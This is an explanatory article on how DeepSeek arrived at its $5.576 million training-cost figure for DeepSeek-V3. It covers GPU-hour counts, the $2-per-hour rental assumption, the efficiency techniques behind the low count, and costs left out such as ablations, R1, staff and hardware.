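# DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million training cost: what the figure counted and what it left out

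## What DeepSeek-V3 is and how the report reached $5.576 million

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. In the accompanying technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of training the model at $5.576 million. Newspapers, investors and politicians soon began citing the number, usually rounded to $5.6 million, and people have argued over it ever since. They often conflate whether the number is accurate, what it measures, and what it implies about the cost of building such a model. The number comes from one paragraph and one small table in the report's introduction.

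Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. It was owned and funded by High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded in 2015. Liang was buying Nvidia chips in bulk for an AI project by 2021, so DeepSeek had its own hardware early on. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and uses 37 billion of them for each token, a short piece of text. DeepSeek put the parameters online for anyone to download. It released V4 and V4.1 in 2026.

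### Three stages, counted in GPU-hours

To train a language model, software first splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token a little more likely. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens.

The arithmetic runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Engineers measure the work in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. A hundred GPUs running for ten days use 24,000 GPU-hours, as do a thousand running for one day. Some GPUs do more work in an hour than others, so a count of GPU-hours means little unless the reader knows which GPU was used.

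DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. The United States has restricted exports of the H100 and the older A100 to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800 and A800, which have fewer external connections, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China* explains, and the United States later restricted those too. According to TechRadar's *A look at the unbelievable Nvidia GPU that powers DeepSeek's AI*, the H800 moves data between the GPUs inside a server more slowly than the H100, which hurts performance on any job spread across many GPUs. Training V3 was such a job, since it used 2,048 H800s in 256 servers of eight.

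The final training run, which produced the released model, had three stages. In pre-training, by far the longest, the model learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens. Context extension then taught it to handle longer inputs, first up to about 32,000 tokens and then 128,000. In post-training, DeepSeek tuned the model to be a useful assistant, using example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. The table here reproduces DeepSeek's hours and dollars for each stage and adds its share of the total in the last column.

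| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | 95.6% |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million | 4.3% |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million | 0.2% |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million | 100% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding.) Post-training, the stage that turned a text predictor into a chatbot, took only five thousand GPU-hours, or about two and a half hours on the full cluster. The accuracy of the total therefore depends almost entirely on the pre-training line.

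That line is easy to rebuild. DeepSeek reported that its cluster needed 3.7 days to get through each trillion tokens:

3.7 days × 24 hours × 2,048 GPUs ≈ 182,000 GPU-hours

The report rounds this to 180,000. Multiplying by 14.8, for the 14.8 trillion tokens, gives 2,664,000, exactly the figure in the table. The match suggests that DeepSeek multiplied a rounded rate instead of adding up logged hours. Starting from 3.7 days per trillion tokens gives about 2.69 million GPU-hours, only roughly 1% more, or some $55,000 at $2 an hour. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take just under 55 days.

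If DeepSeek's account is right, those 55 days included no repeated work. During long runs, a model's errors sometimes jump suddenly, and engineers have to return to an earlier saved copy and train that stretch again. DeepSeek described V3's training as "remarkably stable" and reported no such rollbacks. An outside estimate in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), which applied general formulas for the cost of training to V3, was about 2.5 million GPU-hours, a tenth below the reported count. The count was so low for a model of this size because of V3's design and the engineering of the run.

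### The price of $2 an hour

The dollar column in the table is the hours column multiplied by $2, the rental price per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for the H800. DeepSeek ran the training on its own cluster and paid no rent, so *DeepSeek*, a report from the German technology site heise, rightly calls the sum "hypothetical rental costs".

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes converting GPU-hours to dollars at market rates as the usual way to state a training cost, and gives V3's $5.576 million as an example. It then prices its own training at $2 per H100-hour and gets $2.75 million. Using a common price makes two runs on similar chips comparable even if one lab owns its machines and the other rents. But it also means there is no invoice for $5.576 million to check, so readers can only judge whether $2 per GPU-hour was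 a fair price.

The total is proportional to the assumed price per GPU-hour. The same run costs $2.788 million at $1 an hour, $8.364 million at $3 and $11.152 million at $4. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* estimates close to the same number of hours as DeepSeek but puts the cost at $2.9 million, about half DeepSeek's figure, because it assumes a price that works out at around $1.16 per GPU-hour.

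There is little direct evidence of H800 rents in late 2024. The Next Platform, a trade publication quoted by TechRadar, wrote of the $2 rate that "we have no idea if that is actually the prevailing price in China". Chips made only for China seldom have a public price. *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper on training a small model cheaply, had the same problem with the A800 and used the A100's rent instead. When the price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market launched an index of Chinese GPU rents in September 2026, it said it did so because quotations still varied too much between chips, configurations and contracts to serve as a benchmark (SMM, 2026).

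One actual H800 rental price from 2024 survives, and it is far above $2 per GPU-hour. *AISS Technical Specifications* (2024), from Cyberport, the Hong Kong technology park that runs a subsidy scheme for AI computing, lists a server with eight H800s at HK$320,000 a month. Over a 30-day month, eight GPUs provide 8 × 30 × 24 = 5,760 GPU-hours, so the price is about HK$56, or $7.10, per GPU-hour. At that price, V3's run would have cost nearly $20 million. However, this is a poor guide to what DeepSeek would have paid, because it is a list price for a single server within a subsidy scheme, and a tenant renting 256 servers would expect to negotiate a lower rate.

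H100 rents are better evidence, because the H100 is a sister chip with faster links and had a large rental market by then. KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic*, from October 2024, put Chinese rents at around 75,000 yuan (about $10,500) a month, down from 120,000 to 180,000 yuan earlier that year. The article gives this as the rent "per card", which is very unlikely to be right. At more than $14 an hour, an owner would earn back the price of the chip within months, but a source in the same article expected an H100 centre to need over five years to break even. If the figure is instead the rent for an eight-card server, it comes to about $1.80 per GPU-hour. SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month*, from August 2026, fits that reading. It lists an H100 rental in Zhejiang at 76,000 yuan a month, and SMM's standard monthly rate is for a whole server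 of eight.

Prices outside China depended heavily on the length of the contract. According to the history accompanying *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, H100s on one-year contracts mostly rented for $1.90 to $2.10 an hour in the last quarter of 2024, while on-demand prices ranged from $2.85 to $3.15. The contract price is more informative because most GPU rentals are on contracts of six months or more, at privately negotiated prices, and posted rates often lag behind the market, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

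*$2 H100s*, an October 2024 essay by Cheah, the co-founder of a company that sells access to AI models, gives a different view of the same months. Rents had fallen from a peak of over $8 an hour, and small slices of H100 time were selling at auction for $1 to $2. But DeepSeek used a large cluster with InfiniBand, the fast network needed for training across many servers, and Cheah expected such clusters to keep renting for $2.90 or more.

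DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour is reasonable for its own situation. An owner keeps its machines busy all year, so the natural comparison is a one-year rental contract, and $2 is in the middle of that price range and slightly above the Chinese figure. The assumption is optimistic for a newcomer trying to repeat the run. Renting 2,048 GPUs for only two months would have meant paying something closer to the on-demand price, for a total of roughly $8 million to $9 million.

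| Price per GPU-hour | Where the price comes from | Cost of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | Cheapest short H100 rentals at auction, August 2024 (Cheah) | $2.8 million |
| $1.80 | Chinese H100 rent, October 2024, read as per server (KrASIA) | $5.0 million |
| $2.00 | DeepSeek's assumption for the H800 | $5.6 million |
| $3.00 | Middle of the on-demand H100 range, late 2024 (SemiAnalysis) | $8.4 million |
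| $4.00 | Nvidia's earlier marketing projection for the H100 (Cheah) | $11.2 million |
| $7.10 | Hong Kong list price for the H800, 2024 (Cyberport) | $19.8 million |

H100 rents have risen since, even though the chip is ageing. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, as EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At the transaction price, V3's GPU-hours would cost about $7.6 million.

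### What a rental price pays for

A rent of $2 an hour has to cover much more than electricity. The owner also needs to recover the price of the GPU, servers and network over their working life, pay for cooling and upkeep, and make a profit. Cheah estimated that an H100 cost $50,000 or more to install and maintain, before electricity and cooling. Spread over five years of uninterrupted use, $50,000 is about $1.14 an hour. Cheah also estimated that an owner who bought new H100s and started renting them out below $1.65 an hour would lose money, and one who started below $2.85 would earn less than by investing in the stock market. At $2, the owner would cover the cost of the machine but earn only a small return.

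Owning GPUs is cheaper than renting them for companies that can do it at scale. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能*, a Chinese-language page comparing performance per dollar, estimated that in August 2025 an H100 cost a large cloud company that owned it $1.30 an hour. At that rate, V3's training run would cost $3.6 million. DeepSeek, a hedge fund's subsidiary in Hangzhou, may not have matched a large cloud company's costs, but the gap gives some idea of how much of the $2 rental rate could be the provider's markup.

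Rental prices also differ in what they include. SMM's standard Chinese monthly rate covers a whole eight-GPU server, electricity for the GPUs, storage inside the machine, a public internet connection and value-added tax. Hosting and maintenance services are extra.

The $5.576 million therefore includes some hardware cost, contrary to a common complaint. It covers the wear on 2,048 GPUs over the roughly eight weeks of the run. It excludes the rest of their purchase price and all the time they were idle or used for something else.

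### The sentence after the total

DeepSeek gives the $5.576 million figure in the introduction and says in the same paragraph that it covers only "the official training of DeepSeek-V3", meaning the final training run. The figure excludes the cost of earlier research and of ablation experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data. In an ablation, researchers add or remove one feature to see what difference it makes, and a lab may run a great many of these tests before it settles on a design. DeepSeek gave no figure for the excluded work, so outsiders have had to estimate its size.

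The caveat is clear to anyone who reads the paragraph to its end, but it is missing from the abstract. There DeepSeek stated that V3 needs "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training", without giving a dollar figure or mentioning the experiments. "Full" means all three stages of the run, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean everything DeepSeek spent on the model. The same sentence appears on V3's download page.

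A reader who stops at the abstract can miss the cost figure, as an example in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research tools, shows. An AI fact-checker had to judge the statement that V3 cost about $5.6 million and took "2,788M" GPU-hours. It caught the unit error, which overstated the GPU-hours a thousandfold. But it also quoted the abstract and a blog post as evidence that the $5.6 million was a "community-derived estimate" and that the V3 report gave no such cost. The report gives the figure in its introduction, one sentence before the caveat.

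## Why the training run needed so few GPU-hours

The number of GPU-hours in a training run depends on how much arithmetic the run needs and how fast the chips do it:

GPU-hours = total FLOP ÷ FLOP per GPU-hour

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. A lab can save GPU-hours by choosing a model that needs fewer FLOP per token or by getting more FLOP out of each chip per hour, and DeepSeek worked on both. Anyone can also test DeepSeek's GPU-hour count by estimating V3's total FLOP and calculating how fast the chips must have run.

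### How fast the chips ran

The research group Epoch AI ran this test in early 2025. When the model predicts a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, V3's pre-training needed about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

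Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that comes to 1.23 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, or 343 trillion FLOP per second on each chip. Epoch took the H800's peak speed to be 1,500 trillion FLOP per second in FP8, the 8-bit number format that V3 used for most of its arithmetic. On that basis, the run achieved about 23% of peak speed, a share known as its utilisation.

The real share was probably lower, because Epoch assumed that DeepSeek had the PCIe version of the H800, which is a plug-in card. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes servers in which NVLink and NVSwitch, Nvidia's fast internal connections, join eight GPUs, which suggests the faster SXM version that sits directly on the server's board. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper by DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), confirms that the company uses SXM chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2025)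 write in *DeepSeek Debates* that the H800 has the same computing power as the H100, for which Nvidia gives peaks of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in FP8 and 989 trillion in the 16-bit format BF16. V3 therefore ran at about 17% of the FP8 peak, or 35% of the BF16 peak. The lower share makes DeepSeek's count easier to believe, because the chips didn't have to run as close to their peak to reach it.

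Zhao and colleagues also reported that V3 trained at a measured 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 GPUs. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.3 days, or 2.667 million GPU-hours, within about 0.1% of the original count. They calculated 385 trillion FLOP per second, more than the 343 trillion above, because they included attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. The 6-FLOP rule leaves attention out. Both sets of numbers come from DeepSeek, so the match shows that its account is consistent but does not independently confirm it.

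Neither speed is remarkable for this kind of chip. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports 558 trillion FLOP per second per GPU on 128 H100s, or 56% of the BF16 peak. Small clusters are easier to run efficiently than large ones, but the comparison shows that DeepSeek's GPU-hour count does not require implausibly fast training.

### Fewer operations per token

In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all the parameters. V3 is a mixture of experts (MoE), in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, every token passes through one shared expert and eight experts chosen from the layer's 256 routed experts. Epoch AI calculated that the routed experts hold about 653 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Each token uses one in 32 of those parameters, or about 20 billion, plus about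 17 billion that all tokens share.

For each token, the model calculates a score for every routed expert and picks the eight highest. If too many tokens go to the same experts, the GPUs holding those experts fall behind while others wait. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias and used it in the selection:

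chosen experts = the 8 with the highest (score + bias)

After each training step, the software lowered the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raised the bias of underloaded ones by the same amount. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and the original score still determines how much each chosen expert contributes to the result. DeepSeek also kept a very weak penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence of text.

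DeepSeek compared the bias with the usual penalty on two smaller models. On the larger one, with 229 billion parameters, replacing the penalty with the bias raised the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 40.2 to 46.3 and on GSM8K, a maths test, from 70.7 to 74.5. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.2. In another experiment, a penalty for imbalance across a whole batch of sequences did as well as the bias, and both did slightly better than a penalty for imbalance within each sequence. The gain therefore seems to come from looser balancing, which lets experts specialise, rather than from the bias itself.

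Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from July 2024, shows how much arithmetic the MoE design saved. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta avoided MoE to keep training stable, and it gives the total FLOP in the table. The GPU-hours come from *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey since updated, and the token count comes from *Llama 3.1*, a page of technical notes on the model.

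| | DeepSeek-V3 (pre-training) | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Total FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.6 |
| GPU-hours | 2.664 million | 30.84 million | 11.6 |
| FLOP per GPU-hour | 1.23 × 10¹⁸ | 1.23 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 |

Training Llama took 11.6 times as much arithmetic and as many GPU-hours as training V3. Both runs did the same amount of arithmetic per GPU-hour, so V3's smaller number of active parameters explains nearly all of the difference.

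The match is slightly less exact once attention is included, because attention makes up a larger share of V3's arithmetic than of Llama's. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion FLOP per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama. On those figures, V3 needed about a tenth of the arithmetic and did 12% more of it per GPU-hour. The difference in arithmetic is much smaller when V3 is compared with a smaller dense model. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen needs 394 billion FLOP per token, only 1.6 times as many as V3.

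V3's lower cost per token matters because V3 was not a much worse model than Llama in DeepSeek's own tests after pre-training. V3 scored 87.1 on MMLU against Llama's 84.4, and 61.6 against 49.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama was slightly better at predicting ordinary text. DeepSeek had increased the share of maths and code in its training data since its previous model, V2, so V3's lead in those subjects may not be due entirely to its design.

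### Keeping the chips busy

An MoE model needs less arithmetic, but the arithmetic is harder to do quickly because tokens have to move between GPUs to reach their experts. V3 needed a faster number format and careful scheduling to match Llama's FLOP per GPU-hour.

DeepSeek-V3's training used FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits instead of BF16's 16. In theory, this doubles the speed of the calculations that use it. It also halves the data that GPUs exchange when they send tokens to experts. The drawback is lower precision. Eight bits cover only a narrow range of values, so engineers scale numbers to fit. If they scale a whole table by its largest entry, one extreme value can make all the others much less precise.

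DeepSeek used a separate scale for each small group of numbers. A group was a strip of 1 × 128 values for activations, the intermediate results for each token, and a block of 128 × 128 values for the model's parameters. When DeepSeek also used square blocks for the activation gradients, which guide the adjustment of parameters, training broke down on a model with 16 billion parameters.

Long sums also lost accuracy, because an H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision in the running total when it multiplies FP8 numbers and adds up the results. In a DeepSeek test with sums of 4,096 terms, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. The company's software therefore moved the total to more precise 32-bit storage after every 128 terms. Attention and several other sensitive parts of the model stayed in higher precision throughout.

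To check whether FP8 harmed the model, DeepSeek trained two test models in both FP8 and BF16. One had about 16 billion parameters and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion and was trained on 0.9 trillion. With FP8, the loss, which measures prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 result. This is good evidence that FP8 preserved quality at those sizes, though neither test was as large as V3's run. DeepSeek did not report how much faster the FP8 runs were.

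FP8 was less novel than some coverage suggested. Zhao and colleagues write that no large open model had used it in training before V3, but Patel and colleagues say that leading US labs had done so for some time. If so, FP8 may have given DeepSeek an advantage over Llama, which Meta trained in BF16, but not over those labs' closed models.

Communication between GPUs was the other obstacle. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so most tokens had to leave their GPU at every MoE layer. Epoch AI estimated the traffic at about 10²⁰ bytes by multiplying 2 bytes per number by the 7,168 numbers that represent a token, 8 experts, 58 layers and 14.8 trillion tokens. If all of it went over the InfiniBand network between servers, at 50 gigabytes per second per GPU, it would take more than 11 days. This estimate covers only sending tokens to the experts while the model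 makes its predictions. With the return trips and the traffic needed to adjust the parameters, communication alone could take longer than the 55 days of the whole run.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, communication between GPUs would take about as long as computation if the two were done separately. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, does most of the communication during computation. The company split the model's layers into 16 stages on different GPUs, and small batches of tokens move through the stages as on an assembly line. DualPipe feeds in batches from both ends, so a GPU can compute for one batch while data for another are in transit.

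DualPipe also reduces the time GPUs sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties, although Zhao and colleagues found that this idle time still took up about 2.1 of the 19.9 seconds in each training step. However, DualPipe needs two copies of the model's parameters in memory. Communication also occupied up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU, which could otherwise have done calculations.

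DeepSeek also limited each token to experts in at most four servers, because connections inside its servers are more than three times as fast as those between them. A token crosses the slow network once for each server, and the fast internal links then carry it to the right GPUs. Without the limit, a token's eight experts could be in eight different servers, which would double the traffic on the slow network. This routing made up for a weakness of the H800, whose internal links run at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100.

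DeepSeek credited the low total to all its techniques together and never reported how many GPU-hours each one saved, but rough upper limits can be estimated. FP8 could at most have halved the time spent on arithmetic. If communication had taken as long as computation, with no overlap, the run would have needed about twice as many GPU-hours. Each factor of two is large but well below the elevenfold difference in active parameters. These techniques mainly kept communication from cancelling the savings from MoE. Even with FP8, V3 ran at 385 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, while *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 380 to 430 trillion for Llama in BF16.

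### A better model from the same tokens

Multi-token prediction (MTP) did not reduce the GPU-hours, though it often appears in lists of the techniques that made V3 cheap. During training, V3 predicted the next token and, with a small extra single-layer module, the one after it. The module added some computation, but it was meant to let the model learn more from the same text. After training, DeepSeek could remove the module or use it to generate answers faster.

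DeepSeek trained two pairs of models, with and without MTP. The larger pair had about 229 billion parameters and 540 billion training tokens:

| Test | Without MTP | With MTP |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH (maths) | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| Pile (text prediction, lower is better) | 0.658 | 0.657 |

Most scores rose, but unevenly. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its 9.2-point gain amounts to 15 more correct solutions. MMLU fell slightly on the larger model, though it rose from 50.0 to 53.3 on the smaller one. Text prediction hardly changed on either. MTP probably helped, especially with code, but the tests do not show how much extra training would have produced the same improvement without it.

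DeepSeek's attention design, multi-head latent attention, also did little to reduce the GPU-hours needed for training. It mainly makes V3 cheaper to run once trained, by shrinking the memory the model needs for each conversation.

### Doubts about the count

Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had used far more GPU-hours than it admitted, as some people suspected in January 2025. Because utilisation was low, Epoch AI thought the harder question was why the run had been so expensive, and it attributed the expense to the difficulty of training MoE models efficiently.

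Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, accepted the $6 million at face value in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He also pointed out that outsiders can verify the size of the model, because DeepSeek published it, but not how many tokens it trained on. This matters because GPU-hours rise in proportion to tokens. If DeepSeek had used 20 trillion tokens, pre-training would have taken about 3.6 million GPU-hours instead of 2.664 million.

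A much larger understatement is hard to believe. If the run had cost ten times as much, DeepSeek would have had to train on 148 trillion tokens at the reported speed, or run its chips at a tenth of that speed. Llama used 15.6 trillion tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 used 18 trillion. A tenth of the reported speed would be less than 4% of the chips' BF16 peak, a very poor result for engineers who have published so much on efficiency.

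The much smaller GPU-hour count for context extension is also plausible. DeepSeek's settings for that stage imply about 126 billion tokens, so the reported 119,000 GPU-hours are about five times as many per token as pre-training used. Attention needs more arithmetic per token when inputs are longer. Inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens roughly triple V3's total arithmetic per token, and somewhat less efficient training could explain the rest of the increase.

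The count more likely omits time lost to hardware failures. DeepSeek apparently calculated its pre-training figure from the running speed, which leaves almost no time for stoppages. When it reported no rollbacks, it meant rollbacks after jumps in the model's errors, not after hardware failures. Zhao and colleagues themselves describe crashes and GPU failures that often force costly restarts.

Llama's run suggests how large the loss could have been. At 400 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, the run would have taken about 26.4 million GPU-hours, but the reported total is 17% higher, at 30.84 million. Stoppages may explain part of the difference, since Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs alone. Adding 17% to V3's pre-training would mean about 450,000 more GPU-hours, or $0.9 million at $2 per GPU-hour. V3's actual loss was probably smaller, because a cluster of 2,048 GPUs breaks down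 less often than one of 16,000.

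## What the figure leaves out and how large it may be

Most of the spending missing from the $5.576 million came before the training run or supported it. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and ablations. It did not mention the cost of salaries, collecting training data, or the computing used to generate example answers for post-training.

### Ablations

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the size and token count of enough test models to price some of the ablations. The rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token works for them as it does for V3. For the larger pair of models in the MTP test, it gives

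2 × 6 × 20.9 billion × 540 billion ≈ 13.5 × 10²² FLOP

or about 4% of the arithmetic in V3's pre-training. The table repeats the calculation for each pair of models that DeepSeek trained to test MTP, load balancing and FP8.

| Test | Active parameters | Tokens per model | FLOP for the pair (× 10²²) | Share of V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTP, small | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 3.8 | 1.2% |
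| MTP, large | 20.9 billion | 540 billion | 13.5 | 4.1% |
| Load balancing, small | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 3.8 | 1.2% |
| Load balancing, large | 20.9 billion | 578 billion | 14.5 | 4.4% |
| FP8, small | 2.4 billion (assumed) | 1.33 trillion | 3.8 | 1.2% |
| FP8, large | 20.9 billion (assumed) | 0.9 trillion | 22.6 | 6.9% |
| Total | | | 62 | 19% |

The MTP and load-balancing tests used about 11% as much compute as V3's pre-training, and the FP8 tests bring the total to 19%. At V3's training speed, that is about 500,000 GPU-hours, or $1 million at $2 an hour. Models trained in BF16 probably ran more slowly than V3, which would raise the cost. DeepSeek gave only total parameters for the FP8 models, so the table uses the active parameter counts of the other test models of similar size as estimates.

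The total may also count some models more than once. The small models in the MTP and load-balancing tests all have different scores, so they were probably four separate models. But DeepSeek could have measured one large model after 540 billion tokens for the MTP test and after 578 billion for the load-balancing test, then trained it further for the FP8 comparison. If so, and if one small model was also used in two tests, the total falls to about 14% of the pre-training cost, or $750,000.

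These are only the experiments DeepSeek described in enough detail to price. DeepSeek also compared balancing methods on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The FP8 run that broke down lasted around 300 billion tokens and cost roughly 0.1% as much as V3's pre-training. Papers seldom describe most of the ideas a lab tries and drops, so $1 million is closer to a minimum than to a likely total.

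*DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an Interconnects newsletter essay by a member of the team behind the Olmo models, gives a much higher estimate. It puts the experiments for V3's pre-training at two to four times the computation that DeepSeek reported, which would cost $11 million to $22 million. The estimate is based on labs' common practice of training thousands of models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters before committing to a large run. The author's own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models for Tülu 3, a much smaller post-training project.

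An estimate of two to four times is plausible, but it depends heavily on the mix of experiments. A thousand models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens, would need less than 4% of the arithmetic in V3's pre-training, while 80 models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens, would need about as much as that pre-training did.

### Earlier models and the data they supplied

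V3 inherited its attention design and its type of mixture of experts from DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024. The "prior research" that DeepSeek excluded from its figure presumably includes this work. Patel and colleagues write that developing the attention design alone took a team several months and many GPU-hours. Training a model with V2's 21 billion active parameters on as many tokens as V3, at the same speed, would cost about $3 million. This is only a guide to V2's cost, because V2's token count and speed were different.

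Adding all of V2's cost to V3's would be wrong, because V2 was a product in its own right and later models also used its design. If each model's cost included the full cost of its predecessors, the same money would be counted again with every release.

Other models contributed more directly by generating V3's post-training data, which included 1.5 million fine-tuning examples. For maths, coding and logic, DeepSeek started with answers from an internal version of R1, its reasoning model. These were accurate but often too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train separate expert models for individual subjects, which produced equally accurate but more concise answers. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, DeepSeek-V2.5 generated the answers and human annotators checked them.

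The V3 report doesn't say whether the 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training include any of this, so the best clue is the size of that number. The report excludes experiments on data from its cost figure, but making the data that a model trains on is not an experiment.

At V3's pre-training speed, 5,000 GPU-hours are enough to train on about 28 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained on the 1.5 million fine-tuning examples twice, which would fit within those hours if the examples averaged no more than about 9,000 tokens. They were probably much shorter. The examples DeepSeek later used to fine-tune R1 averaged 5,355 tokens, and V3's were meant to be more concise. Even at R1's average, fine-tuning would take about 2,900 GPU-hours, leaving about 2,100 for reinforcement learning.

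The updated version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper that introduced that model, reports that creating R1's fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU-hours for about 800,000 examples. V3's entire post-training is also put at 5,000 GPU-hours, with roughly twice as many examples. The V3 figure therefore most likely covers only the fine-tuning of the released model and a short period of reinforcement learning. It would exclude the compute used for the internal R1, the expert models and the writing of the examples.

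### What R1 cost

DeepSeek published a cost for R1 in September 2025, when the paper appeared in the journal *Nature*. The version from January had not included one, as CTV News reported. The new figure was $294,000, again at $2 per H800-hour:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (first reasoning model) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
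| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero was a first version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and DeepSeek used its findings from that model to build R1. DeepSeek trained both on 512 H800s, R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80 hours.

The $294,000 figure for R1 has the same limits as V3's $5.576 million. It leaves out the cost of training V3, which R1 started from. Together, the two figures come to about $5.9 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) makes this clear, though its subheading puts the cost of the model at $300,000. The $294,000 also leaves out trial runs on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek mentions without giving their cost.

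Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that R1 cost about $1 million on top of V3, more than three times the published figure. It had to guess how many answers the model generated in each training step, and used 65,536, a number from earlier DeepSeek work. It called this the largest uncertainty in its calculation. In the updated paper, a smaller model trained in the same way as R1-Zero was set to generate only 512 answers per step. If R1-Zero's setting was similar, Epoch AI greatly overestimated both how much arithmetic the training needed and how efficiently it was done, and the two errors partly cancelled out.

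The published cost also weakens an argument by Patel and colleagues. They wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had not said in the paper how much computing R1 took because the amount would reveal how many GPUs it had. DeepSeek later reported using a quarter as many GPUs for R1 as for V3. This doesn't show how many it owned, but the final R1 runs didn't need a large hidden cluster.

The internal R1 that helped train V3 was an earlier model, so its cost may have been different, but a few hundred thousand dollars is a reasonable guess. The expert models would add to that, but probably not enough to match the cost of pre-training.

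### Staff and data

Salaries probably cost more than the final training run. Interconnects counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report and estimated that staff could easily cost over $10 million a year. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's workforce at about 150 and reported claims that it offered some candidates more than $1.3 million. Ten such salaries would total more than twice the $5.576 million, though neither source has payroll records. The staff also worked on other models, so only part of their pay counts toward V3's cost.

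The cost of data is harder to estimate. DeepSeek had to collect, clean and filter 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and the V3 report gives no cost for any of it. Its contributor list names about 30 people under data annotation. The R1 paper reports that, in mathematics alone, DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its pre-training data because they might overlap with test questions. Much of this work would be budgeted as salaries and ordinary computing, so a separate estimate for data could count the same money twice.

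### Renting, buying and the size of the company

Patel and colleagues also object that the reported cost leaves out the total cost of owning the hardware. The rental price covers that cost for the hours of the run, but buying the cluster would cost far more than $5.576 million. Amodei's figures of about $1 billion for 50,000 chips imply $20,000 each, or $41 million for the 2,048 GPUs that trained V3. Interconnects uses a market price of $30,000 for an H100, which would bring the total to $61 million. Neither estimate includes the building or the power supply.

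Buying 2,048 GPUs for $41 million would provide about 90 million GPU-hours over five years of uninterrupted use. V3's training run used 3% of those hours, so its share of the purchase price would be about $1.3 million. Adding the whole $41 million to V3's cost would charge one model for five years of hardware.

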